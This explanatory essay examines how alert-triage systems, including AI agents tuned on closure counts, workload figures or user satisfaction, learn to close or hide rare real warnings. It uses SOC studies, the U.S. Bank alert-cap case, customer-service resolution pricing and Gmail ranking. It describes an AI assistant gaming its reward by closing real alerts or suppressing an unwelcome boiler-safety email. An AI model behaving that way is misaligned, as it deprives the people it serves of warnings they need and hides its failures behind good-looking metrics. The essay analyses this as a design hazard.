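# How AI alert triage rewarded for reducing noise buries rare warnings

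## What alert triage does and why organisations want less noise

Alert triage means deciding which alerts people see and in what order. An alert is any sign that something may be wrong and needs attention, such as a security alarm, a warning on a doctor's screen, a customer complaint or an email from a worried colleague. Many organisations receive far more alerts than their staff can read, so they use software to review them first. Increasingly, this software is an AI system that investigates each alert and either closes it or sends it to a person. Whoever sets up the system has to choose its objective, which is the quantity that training, tuning or payment rewards. The easiest choices are figures the organisation already keeps, such as how fast tickets close, how many items each analyst handles or how satisfied users say they are. A system tuned on these figures can learn to close the rare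 alerts that matter most, without anyone intending it.

Computer security has the best-measured alert queues, so it supplies much of the evidence.

### One alert, from detector to analyst

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's networks and computers for signs of attack. Programs called detectors first compare network traffic and system logs with a set of rules and raise an alert when something matches. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages that follow. Filters remove alerts that look harmless before they reach the analysts' queue, prioritisation ranks the rest, and correlation groups alerts that seem to belong to one incident. A language model may now summarise or investigate alerts at any of these stages. The first person to look at an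 alert is a tier-1 analyst, who dismisses it or passes it to more specialised colleagues.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, reconstructed one such case from the logs of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research computing centre in Illinois. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker got into a database server on which one username had no password, without triggering a detector. At 03:44 the attacker downloaded three files to the server, which then began scanning outside machines, 250 of them within five seconds. That scan matched a rule and raised the first alert. The attack raised 1,101 alerts in all, and at 07:11 an analyst recognised the incident and cut the server off. The same monitor raised more than 16,000 other alerts that day. About a month earlier, the attacker's address had scanned the network on five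 separate days and set off five alerts, which drew no attention.

That first alert was in triage between 03:44 and 07:11. Closing an alert means removing it from the queue without human review. Demoting it means ranking it so low that nobody is likely to read it, which often has the same effect. A false alarm is an alert with no real problem behind it. A miss is a real problem whose alert the system closed or demoted, and the miss rate is the share of real alerts that it closed or demoted. The misses that matter most here involve rare safety signals, which are infrequent alerts that point to serious harm when they are real.

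An AI triage system adds an investigation before the decision. In *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), one language-model agent assigns each alert to a workflow, such as the one for logins from two places too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in the time. Other agents query logs and user records, and a last one weighs the results and writes a report. If any workflow calls for escalation, the alert counts as actionable. Otherwise it gets one of four labels: suspicious but expected behaviour, a flawed detection rule, a data error, or insufficient evidence. The last label deserves scrutiny in any system of this type, because it puts unresolved alerts in the same non-actionable group as harmless ones.

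How well such agents triage depends heavily on their design. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common designs on the same 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario, 225 of them caused by the attack. Each design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Their escalation rates of 8.5% to 14.0% looked efficient but were too low to cover every attack alert, since these made up 18% of the queue. A redesigned system, in which a second agent challenges each proposed decision and a third requires stronger evidence before closing an alert, missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of the queue. This is a large improvement on common alerts, but the test gives very little evidence about rare ones, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scan and only two from an attacker gaining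 higher privileges.

### Why most alerts are false

A detector can be very accurate and still produce mostly false alarms if the base rate, the share of events that are real problems, is low. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) begins with the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are ill, and 99 of them test positive. Of the 999,900 healthy people, 9,999 (1%) also test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill.

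Axelsson then applied the same arithmetic to a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate (the share of intrusive records that raise an alarm) and f for the false alarm rate (the share of harmless records that do). The chance that a given alarm is real is

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

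Here b is 20 in a million, or 0.00002. Suppose detection is perfect, so d is 1. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of alarms are real. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, which sounds excellent for most purposes, only about 2% are. If d falls to 0.7 at the lower false alarm rate, the share of real alarms only drops from about two-thirds to 58%. Harmless records so outnumber the others that this share depends far more on f than on d.

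Measured queues are this bad or worse. Yang and colleagues collected 115.6 million network alerts from the Illinois centre. The centre averaged 134,738 alerts a day between April 2018 and August 2020, and 24,965 a day between December 2020 and July 2022, when the rules were better tuned. The often-quoted range of 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day comes from these two averages. In the second period, an automatic blocker dealt with 44.9% of the alerts, leaving about 13,764 a day for a team of nine, or roughly 1,500 each if all nine worked every day of the year.

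Of the 14.4 million alerts in the second period, 1,114 came from successful attacks, which gives the figure of 0.01%. There were only three such attacks. The database break-in produced 1,101 of the alerts, and the other two attacks produced twelve and one. Without the break-in, the rate falls to about one alert in 1.1 million. The true rate could also be higher than 0.01%, because Yang and colleagues could not explain 24% of the alerts, and some of those may be attacks that nobody noticed. The figure also comes from a single centre with an unusually open network.

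Other sources report similar findings, though none is as thorough. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) recorded 15,060 alerts in under a week from one security tool at one company, including alerts from an attack they staged. They also examined a test dataset in which two of about 130,000 network alerts came from an attack.

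The word "false" can be misleading, however. At the Illinois centre, at least 49% of alerts were what security staff call benign triggers, meaning that the rule matched what its author intended but the organisation had a good explanation, such as a security test it had commissioned or an old system it could not replace. Another 27% were attacks that failed. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) similarly reports that the practitioners interviewed attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers. Triage is therefore harder than weeding out errors, because a commissioned scan and a hostile one can produce the same alert, and telling them apart requires local knowledge that may not be written down anywhere.

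Triage also cannot catch an attack that raises no alert. Four of the eleven successful attacks at the centre between 2018 and 2022 raised no relevant network alert.

### The case for less noise

Analysts overwhelmed by false alerts tend to overlook actual attacks, which Uetz and colleagues call alert fatigue. In the best-known case, the data breach at the American retailer Target, security tools raised alerts before the attack but the SOC did not heed them, according to Yang and colleagues. Ndichu and colleagues report that overloaded analysts also write blanket suppression rules, skim by severity and rely too heavily on the scores their tools supply. Rare alerts are therefore not safe in a noisy queue left alone, because tired analysts decide what to ignore and leave little record of how they decided.

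Hospitals have the same problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a scoping review, covers 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors, of which 30 found mainly negative effects. In some, staff ignored alarms that could have signalled a patient getting worse, or switched the alarms off. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect in the records of 112 primary-care clinicians. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for every five-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated earlier ones about the same patient. The number of patients and visits made no difference, and neither did how long a new alert had been in use. The data are observational and cannot prove cause, but they suggest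 that clinicians accept fewer reminders because of volume and repetition, and repetition is the safest kind of noise to remove.

Even merging repeated alerts can lose information. The Illinois centre's monitor bundled scanning alerts into summaries that left out the addresses of the machines under attack.

Experiments only partly support the common belief that false alarms make analysts miss attacks. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, recruited 52 people at a university, many of them computing students, to judge simulated login alerts. For one group half the alerts were false, and for the other 86% were. (Layman and Roden's "false alarm rate" is the share of alerts that are false, whereas Axelsson's is the share of harmless events that raise an alert.) The second group took about 40% longer, and its median precision,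 the share of escalated alerts that were real, was 0.33 against 0.80. But the two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real alerts they caught, with medians of 0.86 and 0.83. One participant in the noisier group reported escalating many doubtful alerts to avoid missing a threat. Sessions lasted about an hour, which is hardly long enough to wear anyone down, and Layman and Roden point to an earlier phishing experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which detection did suffer when only about 1% of emails were malicious. The share of real alerts in a working queue is closer to that 1%, or well below it. So there is a strong case that cutting noise reduces wasted effort, and it probably also reduces missed attacks where real alerts are very scarce.

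A bolder argument for reducing noise is that human review can itself lower detection. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) models three layers of detectors that together flag 98.4% of attacks, followed by an analyst who correctly confirms 90% of the real attacks that reach review. Final detection is 97.1% when the analyst reviews 12% of the alerts, but drops to 88.5% when the analyst reviews all of them, because the analyst then wrongly dismisses a tenth of the flagged attacks.

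The result depends on the model's assumption that the system acts on every unreviewed alert as if it were a confirmed attack. If the system closed those alerts instead, detection at 12% review would be 0.984 × 0.12 × 0.90, or about 0.11, and it would rise with every further alert that a person read. The model also selects alerts for review at random, keeps the analyst's detection rate at 90% however many alerts arrive (so it ignores fatigue) and uses no data from a working SOC. Acting on nearly every alert also leads to more action against harmless activity, with a probability of 0.126 at 12% review compared with 0.007 at full review. The calculation is a fair reminder that analysts make mistakes, and it may justify automatic action where a wrong action does little harm, but it doesn't support closing alerts unseen.

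Analysts find more attacks in the same hours when they work down a list that ranks real alerts above false ones well. Uetz and colleagues scored alerts by simple features: the rule's severity, the number and variety of alerts from the same machine around that time, how rare that kind of alert was and how irregular its timing was. Across eight datasets, the chance that a randomly chosen real alert outranked a randomly chosen false one averaged 0.92 with the combined score, compared with 0.72 for severity alone and 0.5 for guesswork.

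The most helpful features rank attacks higher when they set off many alerts or many kinds of alert. They would have moved the database break-in to the top of the list. But when someone used an internal account at the same centre to mine cryptocurrency, it raised only one alert, so these counts would not have raised its rank. Rarity alone did slightly worse than random guessing on average, although in one dataset 98% of the alerts came from the attack, so attack alerts there were not rare.

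### When the measure becomes the target

An organisation that wants less noise wants its analysts to spend their time on real problems. It usually tracks progress with a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that goal, such as the number of alerts that reach the analysts. As long as nobody is trying to change that number, a fall is decent evidence that the detectors have improved.

Goodhart's law is the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart introduced the idea in a 1975 article on UK monetary policy, arguing that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The shorter wording came later. In triage, the alert count breaks down as a measure because closing a real alert lowers it by as much as closing a false one. The severity of the problem depends on how hard the system optimises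 the proxy and where the proxy differs from the real aim.

This can happen without bad intent, because tuning keeps whichever settings score well, and missed attacks left out of the score don't count against them. People under the same pressure also drift towards silencing alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traces nine years of edits to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. When a rule keeps firing on something harmless, a maintainer adds an exclusion, and the rule stays silent in that circumstance from then on. In December 2022, for example, a rule that detects the deletion of important scheduled tasks was raising an alert at every upgrade of Microsoft's Defender antivirus, so the maintainer made it ignore any deletion by a machine account. The fix was sensible, but the rule and repository contain no guidance on when to reconsider it.

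Over the nine years, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. They found no sign that maintainers removed exclusions sooner when the rule was the only one in the collection covering a given attack technique. Maintainers made these edits by hand, without a numerical target, so they are only an analogy for a tuned AI system. They show how many reasonable decisions, each made to quiet one noisy rule, can together reduce what an organisation can detect.

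### An example queue

In a hypothetical queue of 100,000 alerts a year, reviewing each alert costs one unit, whatever it turns out to be.

| Kind of alert | Number a year | Cost of one miss | Cost of missing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and common | 500 | 10 | 5,000 |
| Real and severe | 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| False | 99,495 | 0 | 0 |

About one alert in 200 is real, a much higher share than in the Illinois queue. Even so, reviewing every alert would cost 100,000 units, nearly twice the 55,000 lost by closing them all. It is therefore rational to want less noise, though how much to filter out depends on the costs involved.

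Suppose two triage systems each close 90,000 alerts. The first closes only false alarms, while the second closes 89,995 false alarms and the five severe alerts. Both cut the queue by 90% and save 90,000 units of review, so they look identical on a chart of analyst workload. But the organisation loses 50,000 units more with the second system.

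## Judging objectives based on closure speed and workload

Anyone choosing or judging an objective can work out on paper, before the system closes any alerts, whether the objective rewards closing real ones. They can list the reward for each possible decision, then calculate how likely a real problem has to be before review has a higher expected reward than closing. This works equally well for an analyst's bonus, a vendor's fee or the reward in a reinforcement-learning experiment.

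### The break-even probability

A system can close an alert or send it for review, and the alert can be false or real. That makes four payoffs:

- a is the payoff for closing a false alarm.
- b is the payoff for reviewing a false alarm.
- c is the penalty for closing a real alert.
- d is the payoff for reviewing a real alert.

Suppose the chance that an alert is real is p. Closing it earns (1 − p)a − pc on average, and reviewing it earns (1 − p)b + pd. Closing therefore pays better when

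(1 − p)(a − b) > p(c + d)

Here a − b is what closing gains if the alert is false, and c + d is what closing loses if the alert is real. Solving for p gives

p < (a − b) / ((a − b) + (c + d))

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. When the probability that an alert is real falls below it, the objective gives closing the alert a higher expected reward than reviewing it. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general rule for choosing between two actions when there are two possible truths. The formula holds if closing earns more reward for a false alarm and reviewing earns more for a real alert.

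In the example queue, reviewing any alert carries a loss of one unit, so b and d are both −1. Closing a false alarm loses nothing, so a is 0. Missing a common problem loses 10 units, so the break-even probability is 1 / (1 + 9), or 1 in 10. Missing a severe problem loses 10,000 units, which lowers the break-even probability to 1 in 10,000. An alert with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being real is therefore worth closing if it points to a common problem, but well worth reviewing if it points to a severe one.

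Changes that look minor can move these figures a long way:

| Objective | Break-even, common problem | Break-even, severe problem |
|---|---|---|
| Full costs of the example queue | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Full costs, with review time counted twice | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Full costs, but only one miss in 100 comes to light | Closing always pays | 1 in 100 |
| A flat penalty of 10 for every miss | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
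| Accuracy | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Number of alerts closed | Closing always pays | Closing always pays |

A designer can easily count an analyst's time twice by rewarding the system one unit for each alert it closes and penalizing it one unit for each alert it sends to review, since both units represent the same few minutes of work. Elkan found a similar mistake in a well-known dataset on bank loans. Its cost table charged one unit for turning away a good applicant and nothing for turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same in both cases. Elkan's remedy is to measure every payoff from the same starting point.

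A penalty also has no effect unless someone discovers the miss. If only one miss in 100 is discovered, the expected penalty for closing a severe alert drops from 10,000 units to 100. For a common alert, it drops to 0.1 units, which is too little to justify investigating it.

A flat penalty, which treats every miss as equally bad, does the most harm to severe alerts. If an organisation sets the penalty to suit common problems, the system will close a severe alert that has a 1-in-20 chance of being real, saving one unit of review at an expected loss of 500.

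Accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, counts a missed real alert and a wasted review as equally bad. A system rewarded for accuracy therefore does best by closing any alert that is more likely false than real. Elkan points out that standard learning methods are designed to maximize accuracy and so use a decision threshold of one half. When real cases are rare, one widely used method for building decision trees often prunes the whole tree to a single answer, the more common class. In the example queue, that answer would be right 99.5% of the time but would close every real alert.

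Even with the right payoffs, a system can close the wrong alerts if its estimate of p is wrong. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a simple, common classifier, usually ranks cases in the right order but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1. A system with a break-even probability of 1 in 10,000 will close an alert that it rates at 1 in 50,000, even if the true chance is 1 in 5,000. Few organisations have enough severe incidents on record to notice an error of that size.

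### Closure counts and closure times

Now suppose the objective is simply the number of alerts closed without review. Closing earns one point whether the alert is false or real, and reviewing earns nothing. So a is 1, b and d are 0, and c is −1, because closing a real alert brings a reward instead of a penalty. The condition for closing becomes 1 − p > −p, which is true at every probability, including certainty. (The break-even formula would divide by zero here, which is why the inequality is the safer thing to check.)

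In Elkan's terms, closing an alert dominates reviewing it, because closing scores at least as well whether or not the alert is real. The best policy under these objectives therefore never reviews anything. Better detection doesn't help, because even a model that identified every real alert correctly would close those alerts too.

Average closure time does not depend on whether the alerts were real. If software closes an alert in two seconds and a person needs 20 minutes, the average is lowest when the software closes every alert unseen. The number of alerts per analyst has the same flaw, as does the deflection rate, which is the share of customer enquiries that never reach a member of staff.

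Hardly anyone would use such an objective alone, because the system would quickly empty the queue. A more plausible design adds a bonus for each closed alert to otherwise sensible payoffs. If the bonus is nine units and the example queue's full costs still apply, the break-even probability for a severe problem rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. For a common problem it rises to 1, so the system closes every such alert that is not certain to be real. The queue would still contain some alerts and would look normal.

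Security teams have long measured their human analysts on similar figures. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC*, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that counting tickets or timing their closure gives analysts a reason to dismiss alerts as false positives instead of investigating them. Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead* adds that IT service desks use the same ticket-based metrics. They make more sense there because someone whose printer still doesn't work will complain if the ticket is closed, whereas an attacker won't complain when the SOC closes an alert. Chismon's warning is expert opinion without measurements, but it agrees with the arithmetic.

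Chismon would judge a SOC by how quickly it detects and responds to attacks. This is much closer to what an organisation wants, but it leaves out attacks that nobody detects, because they have no detection time. An analyst at the Illinois centre took about three and a half hours to recognise the database break-in. If nobody there had ever noticed it, the centre's average detection time would have looked better. Chismon's advice to run simulated attacks largely solves this problem, since the testers know when each attack began and can count the ones the SOC never found.

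Chismon thinks managers may still track ticket numbers for their own use, but should not report them to outsiders and arguably should not show them to analysts. Chismon's suggestion that SOCs hold detection rules to hard limits on false positives needs more care. A rule whose alerts are real one time in 1,000 would fail almost any such limit, but its alerts are worth reading if a miss costs 10,000 times as much as a review.

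### Alert caps at U.S. Bank

The best-documented case of a workload objective burying real alerts comes from banking. American banks must monitor transactions for signs of money laundering and file a suspicious activity report with the government when they find something they cannot explain. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a US Treasury bureau, enforces these rules, and its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how U.S. Bank broke them.

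The bank used commercial software that ran 22 queries over its transactions and raised an alert when one matched. From at least 2009 until July 2014, the bank set the software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, and it capped the six queries that produced the most alerts. For much of that period it had 25 to 30 investigators. An employee noted that the number of alerts they worked was "based solely on staffing levels", and FinCEN concluded that the bank kept the caps because they let it employ fewer people.

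The bank also had a rule against repeated alerts. After an account triggered an alert, the queries could not generate another for it for 90 days, no matter how suspicious the new activity looked and even if the earlier alert had led to a report. The rule therefore removed new evidence about accounts that investigators already had reason to suspect, as well as repetition. A limited review of three queries in 2013 concluded that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts.

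For several years from 2007, the bank's investigators reviewed a sample of the alerts that fell just below the limits, which the bank would otherwise have ignored. This was a good way to find out what the caps were missing. In November 2011, staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions sampled over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. If an alert has a 50% chance of being real, closing it without review makes sense only if the time saved is worth more than half the harm of missing a real one, which seems unlikely when a review takes an investigator a few hours.

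A cap can produce such a result because it isn't based on a break-even probability. The number of alerts stays fixed while the number of suspicious transactions changes, so in a busy month the software discards alerts it would have kept in a quiet one. In a 2009 memo, the head of the bank's anti-money-laundering programme projected that alerts would increase by 47% and described the staff as "stretched dangerously thin". Under a fixed cap, such growth makes the discarded alerts more likely to be real.

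Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds and review more alerts, but the bank stopped the sampling in April 2012. FinCEN found that it did so because the results showed a continuing problem that the bank was failing to address.

The bank later reviewed old transactions and filed 2,121 late reports covering more than $700 million. Suppressed alerts account for 1,528 of those reports and more than $318 million. The rest resulted from other failings, such as weak checks on high-risk customers and a failure to monitor transfers made through a money transmitter. The figures for suppressed alerts understate how much the bank missed, because each review covered only six months of a practice that lasted at least five years.

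The 50% figure describes only alerts just below the limits, where real ones were probably most common, so it should not be applied to every alert the bank suppressed. The later reviews generated more than 24,000 alerts across all the failings and led to about one report for every eleven, although one report may cover several alerts. Separately, a consultant sampled 68 accounts that had fallen below the limits in 2013 and found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 (38%).

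The bank's software was rule-based and managers chose the caps, so the case is good evidence of what a workload objective does to real alerts, but it isn't evidence that a trained model would discover the same shortcut. Employees could see the caps in the software's settings and object to them, but if a model learned to close a certain kind of alert, no setting would show it.

Managers later discouraged their successors from removing the caps or disclosing them to the bank's regulator, and the chief compliance officer deleted references to the caps from a presentation for the chief executive. FinCEN quotes a 2013 memo in which the officer running the programme described it as an effort to use "smoke and mirrors". This concealment helps to explain why the caps lasted so long, but it did not cause the missed reports. An honest bank with the same caps would have missed the same transactions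 in the first month. The decision to stop sampling may have been part of the cover-up, but a manager who only wanted to save investigators' time would also have been tempted to make it.

FinCEN set the penalty at $185 million for all the violations together. The fine came years after the staffing decisions, so it had little effect on them, although a fine of that size in principle makes c very large. The employee who managed the software had earlier told a colleague that an independent check of the system would cost at least "tens of thousands", and that the bank could manage without one until a regulator insisted.

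### Customer service sold by the resolution

Customer service ought to be safer, because customers can complain when a company closes their problem without solving it. *Zendesk moves beyond ticket closures with outcome-based AI* (Caruana, 2026) notes that companies typically measure support teams by the number of calls they take and close. Several vendors of AI agents now offer to charge for results instead, though the effect depends on what counts as a result. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a survey by the investment firm ICONIQ in which 23% of companies building AI products used this pricing, up from 18% six months earlier.

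Intercom charges $0.99 for each problem that its AI agent, Fin, resolves. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* defines two kinds of resolution. In a confirmed resolution, the customer says that the answer helped. In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. When businesses use Fin with another company's helpdesk software, 24 hours of silence counts as a resolution, according to Fin's pricing page. The customer may have solved the problem, given up or phoned instead. Intercom acknowledges that it charges when a frustrated customer simply leaves.

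Intercom has several safeguards. It cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. It does not charge if Fin's last message was a question the customer never answered, or if Fin hands the conversation to a person because it detects frustration, which it does by default. Oddly, there is an exception when a customer asks for a person. Fin can first ask for some details, depending on a setting the business controls. If the customer then stops replying, Intercom counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it.

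Under these terms, Intercom earns $0.99 when a conversation ends in silence and nothing when Fin escalates because the customer wants a person. If Fin ends a conversation wrongly and the customer comes back, Intercom loses the fee but pays no penalty, so it is no worse off than if Fin had escalated. If the customer doesn't come back, Intercom keeps the $0.99. Judged by the fee alone, ending a conversation therefore never pays less than escalating it, however likely it is that the problem remains.

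Intercom has interests beyond the fee, since businesses can cancel their contracts if their customers are unhappy. The pricing terms also don't show how Intercom trains Fin, and they are no evidence that it tunes Fin to leave problems unsolved. But the count of resolutions goes up when customers give up, and a buyer who judges the service by that count is relying on a figure with this flaw.

Zendesk, a larger rival, has criticised this way of counting. In *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters*, Zendesk vice president Marshall (2025) complains that other vendors count abandoned chats and generic replies as resolved. Marshall has a product to sell, but the examples are fair. In one, a customer asks about a refund's status, the AI replies that refunds take five to seven business days, and the conversation ends without anyone confirming that the company has issued the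 refund.

Zendesk charges for a resolution only if the customer does not follow up for 72 hours and a language model then judges from the conversation that the AI agent met the request. Zendesk calls a conversation that passes this review a "verified resolution" and one that fails a "contained resolution," which it does not charge for. These terms improve on Intercom's because the customer's silence alone does not earn the fee.

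Zendesk's customer dashboard counts resolutions less strictly than its billing does. Until May 2026, the automated resolution rate was the share of all conversations that were verified resolutions. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that the rate now also includes contained resolutions, and warns customers that it may rise as a result. If 400 of 1,000 conversations are verified resolutions and 200 are contained, the rate goes from 40% to 60% with no change in the service. In some of the extra 200, Zendesk's own model did not classify the problem as solved. The dashboard still lists the two kinds separately, and the verified figure is the better one for setting targets.

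In November 2026 Zendesk went further with Zendesk Unlimited, a plan still in early access. It charges from $0.99 for an issue resolved "by AI, a human, or both" (Tutova, 2026, *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service*). Zendesk earns the same fee whether its AI resolves a difficult complaint or passes it to a person who resolves it, so a and b are equal for that choice and the fee gives Zendesk no reason to avoid the handoff. However, the business that buys the service still pays its staff, so it still has a reason to prefer that the AI handle everything.

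### What a resolution check cannot see

All these safeguards depend on either the customer's later behaviour or the text of the conversation. A customer who gives up on the chat and telephones instead has not returned to the same conversation, so Intercom's reversal rule does not apply. Before the May 2026 changes, Zendesk likewise treated one person's visits through different channels, browsers or devices as separate interactions. Neither system records that a customer has moved to a competitor.

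The 72-hour waiting period is another limit, because a customer who expects a refund within five to seven business days has no reason to complain that soon. Marshall's own example would therefore pass the waiting period, and only the language model could catch it. The model can't determine from the conversation alone whether the money ever arrived. It can detect an evasive answer, but a confident false statement that the company has issued the refund looks much like a true one.

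Zendesk also owns the dedicated evaluation model whose results determine the bill, though TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* reports the company's promise that the model would verify every resolution independently. A buyer can check the model's results by having staff read a random sample of verified conversations and contact some of the customers. A sample of a few hundred would give a useful estimate of the ordinary error rate, but it would probably contain no example of a complaint that arrives once in 10,000 conversations.

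The most serious weakness for rare safety signals remains even if the check works perfectly. Suppose a customer writes that a phone charger became too hot to touch and asks for a replacement. The AI agent apologises and sends one. The customer is satisfied, stays silent for 72 hours and would confirm, if asked, that the company had solved the problem. A careful reader would mark the conversation as resolved. But the manufacturer misses a warning about a possible fire hazard, because the check measures whether the customer got what they wanted, and this customer never asked anyone to investigate the charger.

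A business can deal with this for dangers it anticipates. Intercom lets its customers write procedures that end in a handoff to a person, and it charges the same $0.99 when Fin completes one as when Fin resolves the problem alone. A procedure for reports of overheating would therefore bring the charger to someone's attention at no loss to Intercom. Contract terms can correct the incentive more broadly, but a procedure covers only the complaints its author expected, which are unlikely to include the first report of a new fault.

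## Judging objectives based on inbox calm and user satisfaction

The customer with the overheated charger was satisfied, but the manufacturer still missed the warning. When an organisation tunes a triage system on satisfaction, it relies on recipients to judge their messages. They judge most mail well, since nobody knows better whether a newsletter was worth opening. Warnings are harder to judge because people react when a warning arrives, but its value depends on what happens later.

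### A warning rated on the day it arrives

Suppose the manager of a block of flats gets an email on a Friday evening from a contractor who has worked there once. The contractor thinks a safety valve on the boiler may be sticking and suggests turning the boiler off until someone can test it, which would leave the tenants without hot water all weekend. If acting on the email does one unit of harm and ignoring a faulty valve does 1,000 on average, acting is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 1 in 1,000. Here the chance is 1 in 50, so the manager should clearly see the email, even though it is probably a false alarm.

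Suppose an AI assistant decides whether to show the email, and earns one point for a thumbs-up and loses one for a thumbs-down. If eight managers in ten would give this email a thumbs-down and two a thumbs-up, showing it earns −0.6 on average. Hiding it earns 0, because managers can't rate a message they never saw. The manager doesn't yet know whether the valve is faulty, so the rating can't depend on that. In the notation used for closure counts, b and d are both −0.6, while a and c are 0. The condition for closing becomes 0.6(1 − p) > −0.6p, which is true for every p, so the assistant does best by hiding the email even if the valve is certain to be faulty.

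If most managers welcomed warning emails, the assistant would get the best ratings by showing all of them, including the foolish ones. Same-day ratings reflect how people react to a kind of message. They reflect whether the message is true only to the extent that readers can tell, and readers can't judge this well when a warning is ambiguous.

The manager may also never credit the assistant for showing the email. If a technician tests the valve and finds it stuck, the manager has a reason to be grateful. If the technician simply replaces it, nobody learns whether the email prevented an accident. If the valve turns out to be fine, the cold weekend will seem unnecessary, although turning the boiler off was the right decision on the evidence. If the assistant hides the email and the boiler fails, the manager will probably blame the valve rather than the assistant.

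### What inbox ranking predicts

An inbox tool can also infer which messages matter from what people do with their mail. Google launched an early example, Priority Inbox, in 2010. Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, in *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, describe a model that predicts the probability that the user will act on a message within a window that opens less than 24 hours after delivery and closes some days later. Opening the message, replying to it and correcting its importance mark by hand all count as acting on it.

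The model learns from the gap between its prediction, p, and what the user did. If the user acts within the time window, the error is 1 − p, and the model raises its scores for similar messages. If the user had a chance to see the message and did nothing, the error is −p, and the model lowers those scores. Messages the user had no chance to see don't count, and neither do actions outside the window. The inputs include the share of a sender's mail that the recipient reads, words in the subject line and whether the user started the conversation. Each message's score is the sum of the outputs of a model shared by all users and a smaller personal model.

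This objective doesn't reward comfort. The manager may well open an email with a subject line about a boiler fault, which would raise the scores of similar emails. But the manager has had little contact with the contractor, so the personal model has little data that would raise the email's rank. The model also learns to demote awkward emails that the manager leaves unopened, and it learns nothing from those opened after the window has closed.

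The model was right about 80% of the time when measured against users' later actions, and its false negative rate was three to four times its false positive rate. Aberdeen and colleagues point out that people open plenty of mail they consider unimportant, which makes many of these apparent misses correct from the user's point of view. This is plausible for newsletters, but the paper doesn't count warnings separately. On 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand, mostly to correct mistakes, the error rate was 45% with the shared model alone and 31% with personal models and personal thresholds.

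Google used personal thresholds because users disagreed about how bad it is to miss a message compared with seeing a useless one. When someone keeps correcting the marks in the same direction, the system moves that person's threshold. This is a sensible way to let people choose how much mail to see. However, each user's single threshold applies to boiler warnings and lunch invitations alike, so it has the same weakness as a flat penalty.

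Google judged the feature by the time it saved. About 2,000 employees who used it spent 6% less time reading mail than colleagues who received similar amounts, and 13% less time on unimportant mail. Takacsi-Nagy (2010) reported in *A Priority Inbox update* that typical users outside the company spent 15% less time reading email than non-users. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the feature probably saved some time. Reading time, like an alert count, can't show whether anything important was missed. Aberdeen and colleagues also found that users became more confident about archiving or deleting mail in bulk, so they may soon delete a warning that the feature has demoted.

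### What current assistants optimise

Gmail still learns from users' behaviour. According to Google's *Importance markers in Gmail*, Gmail uses whom they email and how often, and which messages they open, answer, star, archive or delete. Users can tell it to ignore their past actions.

Google's newer AI Inbox uses the company's Gemini models to turn mail into a list of suggested tasks and a summary of topics. By October 2026 it was available in the United States, in English only, to paying business users and Google AI subscribers (Mehta, 2026, *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*). In *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, Google promises to filter out "clutter" and says the feature identifies a user's most important contacts from signals such as how often they exchange email. Google's examples of high-stakes items are a bill due tomorrow and a dentist's reminder,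 which are routine messages with a known deadline, while the boiler email has neither a familiar sender nor a due date.

Google's *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox* explains that the feature draws only on the "Primary" tab and skips anything the user has archived, deleted, muted or snoozed. Users can give positive or negative feedback on each item in the list. An item that never made the list has no feedback button, so users can report an unwelcome task much more easily than a missing one. Google doesn't explain in these documents whether the feedback trains the ranking or what the ranking maximises.

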